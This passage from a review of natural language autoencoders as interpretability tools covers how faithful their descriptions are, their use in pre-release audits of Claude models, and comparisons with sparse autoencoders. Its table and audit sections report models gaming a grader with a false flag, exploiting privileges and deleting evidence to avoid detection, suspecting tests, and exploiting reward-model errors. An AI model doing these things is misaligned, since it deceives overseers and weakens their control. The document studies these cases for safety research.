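Individual falsehoods barely change the training score. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment in which changing one claim to a fluent falsehood increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. The altered description still identified its own activation among 40 candidates 94.9% of the time, compared with 95.0% for the original. A description can therefore identify an activation even when one of its claims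 is false, a point Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise in their title, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*.

Lek and colleagues found that true information can also go unrewarded. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess does not improve. They instead trained the reconstructor on the whole range of activations that fit a description, which kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims.

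More training doesn't reliably reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues retrained three models and found that the rate rose as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a judge reward true claims and penalise false ones for the last 50 rounds of training, which made the claims considerably more accurate. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

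Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than claims about names and quotations, and that claims recurring at several positions were more often true than isolated ones. They could check this only for claims about the text. Nobody knows whether the same pattern holds for claims about what the model is planning or suspects.

### Examining models before release

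Developers publish a *system card* with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic used NLAs when examining Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reviewed several of the cases. The table paraphrases the states named in the descriptions.

| State named | Behaviour | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's first language is Russian | An early Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian | It still did so after researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne" in the message. They later found training examples with translated prompts and untranslated replies |
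| The answer, 491, is already worked out | Opus 4.6 reported 491, although a rigged tool had returned 492 | Tracing the effects of individual features showed a stronger influence from the earlier calculation than from the tool |
| A grader will check this work | Mythos Preview used a forbidden macro and added a flag saying it had used none | Steering experiments in a simpler task, on Opus 4.6 |
| This is a test | No single behaviour | Readings rose and fell with steering, and tended to fall when test prompts became more realistic |

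The researchers usually saw the behaviour before they read the description, so most of these are explanations after the fact. The Russian case is the most impressive, because the description suggested what sort of faulty training data to look for, and the researchers found it. The arithmetic case shows why it matters where in the text a description appears. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the word where the model gave its answer and not before it. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

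Bazzani and Mossing mention two more cases. An early Mythos Preview used an exploit to gain extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence, and the descriptions presented the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. In training transcripts from Claude Opus 4.8, descriptions referred to a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. All of these are selected examples, so they don't show how often a description misleads an investigator.

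Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed a suspicion of being tested in 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions, and under 1% of ordinary conversations with users. The researchers sampled 50 positions in each transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Under this rule, if only 0.3% of descriptions falsely mentioned a test, about 14% of transcripts would be counted. False mentions are unlikely to be that common everywhere, because the rate for ordinary conversations was so low, but they could be more common on text that looks like an exam question.

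In the blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written reasoning did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using NLA readings to compare conditions, not to measure how strongly a model believes something.

Anthropic also ran an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigated a model with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known errors in a reward model, the system that scores replies during training. Without access to the training data, agents with an NLA found this common cause 12–15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for agents without one. Sparse autoencoders had a latent for chocolate in recipes but none for exploiting a reward model's errors. In this case, the NLA's unlimited vocabulary included a single state that explained many habits, which was missing from the autoencoders'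 fixed list.

The comparison was unequal, however, because the verbaliser began as a copy of the model under investigation and so had already learned about the reward model's errors. The sparse autoencoder had learned only from generic text.

### The same questions for every tool

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison in *Would this change your answer?*. They collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. After the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30.

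An AI predictor then read the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the chance that the edit would change the behaviour. It had either the transcript alone or the transcript plus a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or an NLA. Each tool was tested on the same claims, with up to five calls per claim. None of the three improved on the transcript alone for either model in the main test. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another AI model spent a night trying to improve the prompts and settings.

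The tools affected the predictions, but helpful and misleading outputs cancelled each other out. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the thing that the edit changed and the behaviour. However, the NLA's outputs explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where the edit actually affected the behaviour. Chalmers's complaint about lists of active concepts seems to apply to free text as well.

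How much a description helps also depends on the reader. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts about writers, such as the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essay. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the essay, did much better than Qwen did with either. Opus 4.8 was also the main predictor in the contest over prompt edits, so it may already have learned from the transcript most of what the tools could offer.

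To compare a short list of kinds fairly with a long one, researchers would have to give each list the same inputs, labelled examples, training budget and reader, and limit the length of the descriptions. Karvonen and colleagues capped the number of calls, but a call to the sparse autoencoder could return 480 labels, 15 at each of 32 positions, while a call to the NLA could return 32 descriptions of several paragraphs each. Researchers would also have to test the predictions on unfamiliar inputs and after interventions, since the "living room" latent looked nearly perfect until the text was in French.

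None of these studies does all of this. Kantamneni and colleagues come closest to varying only the number of kinds. They compared dictionaries with between about 16,000 and a million latents on the same questions and found that size made little difference, though letting each detector use more latents did help. But they were predicting properties of a text, not what the model would do next, and even their smallest dictionary was far longer than a list such as the 171 emotion words. If messages were limited in length, a short list would have an advantage because its entries take fewer bits to name, so a message of the same length could cover more of the conversation. No one has yet measured this advantage.
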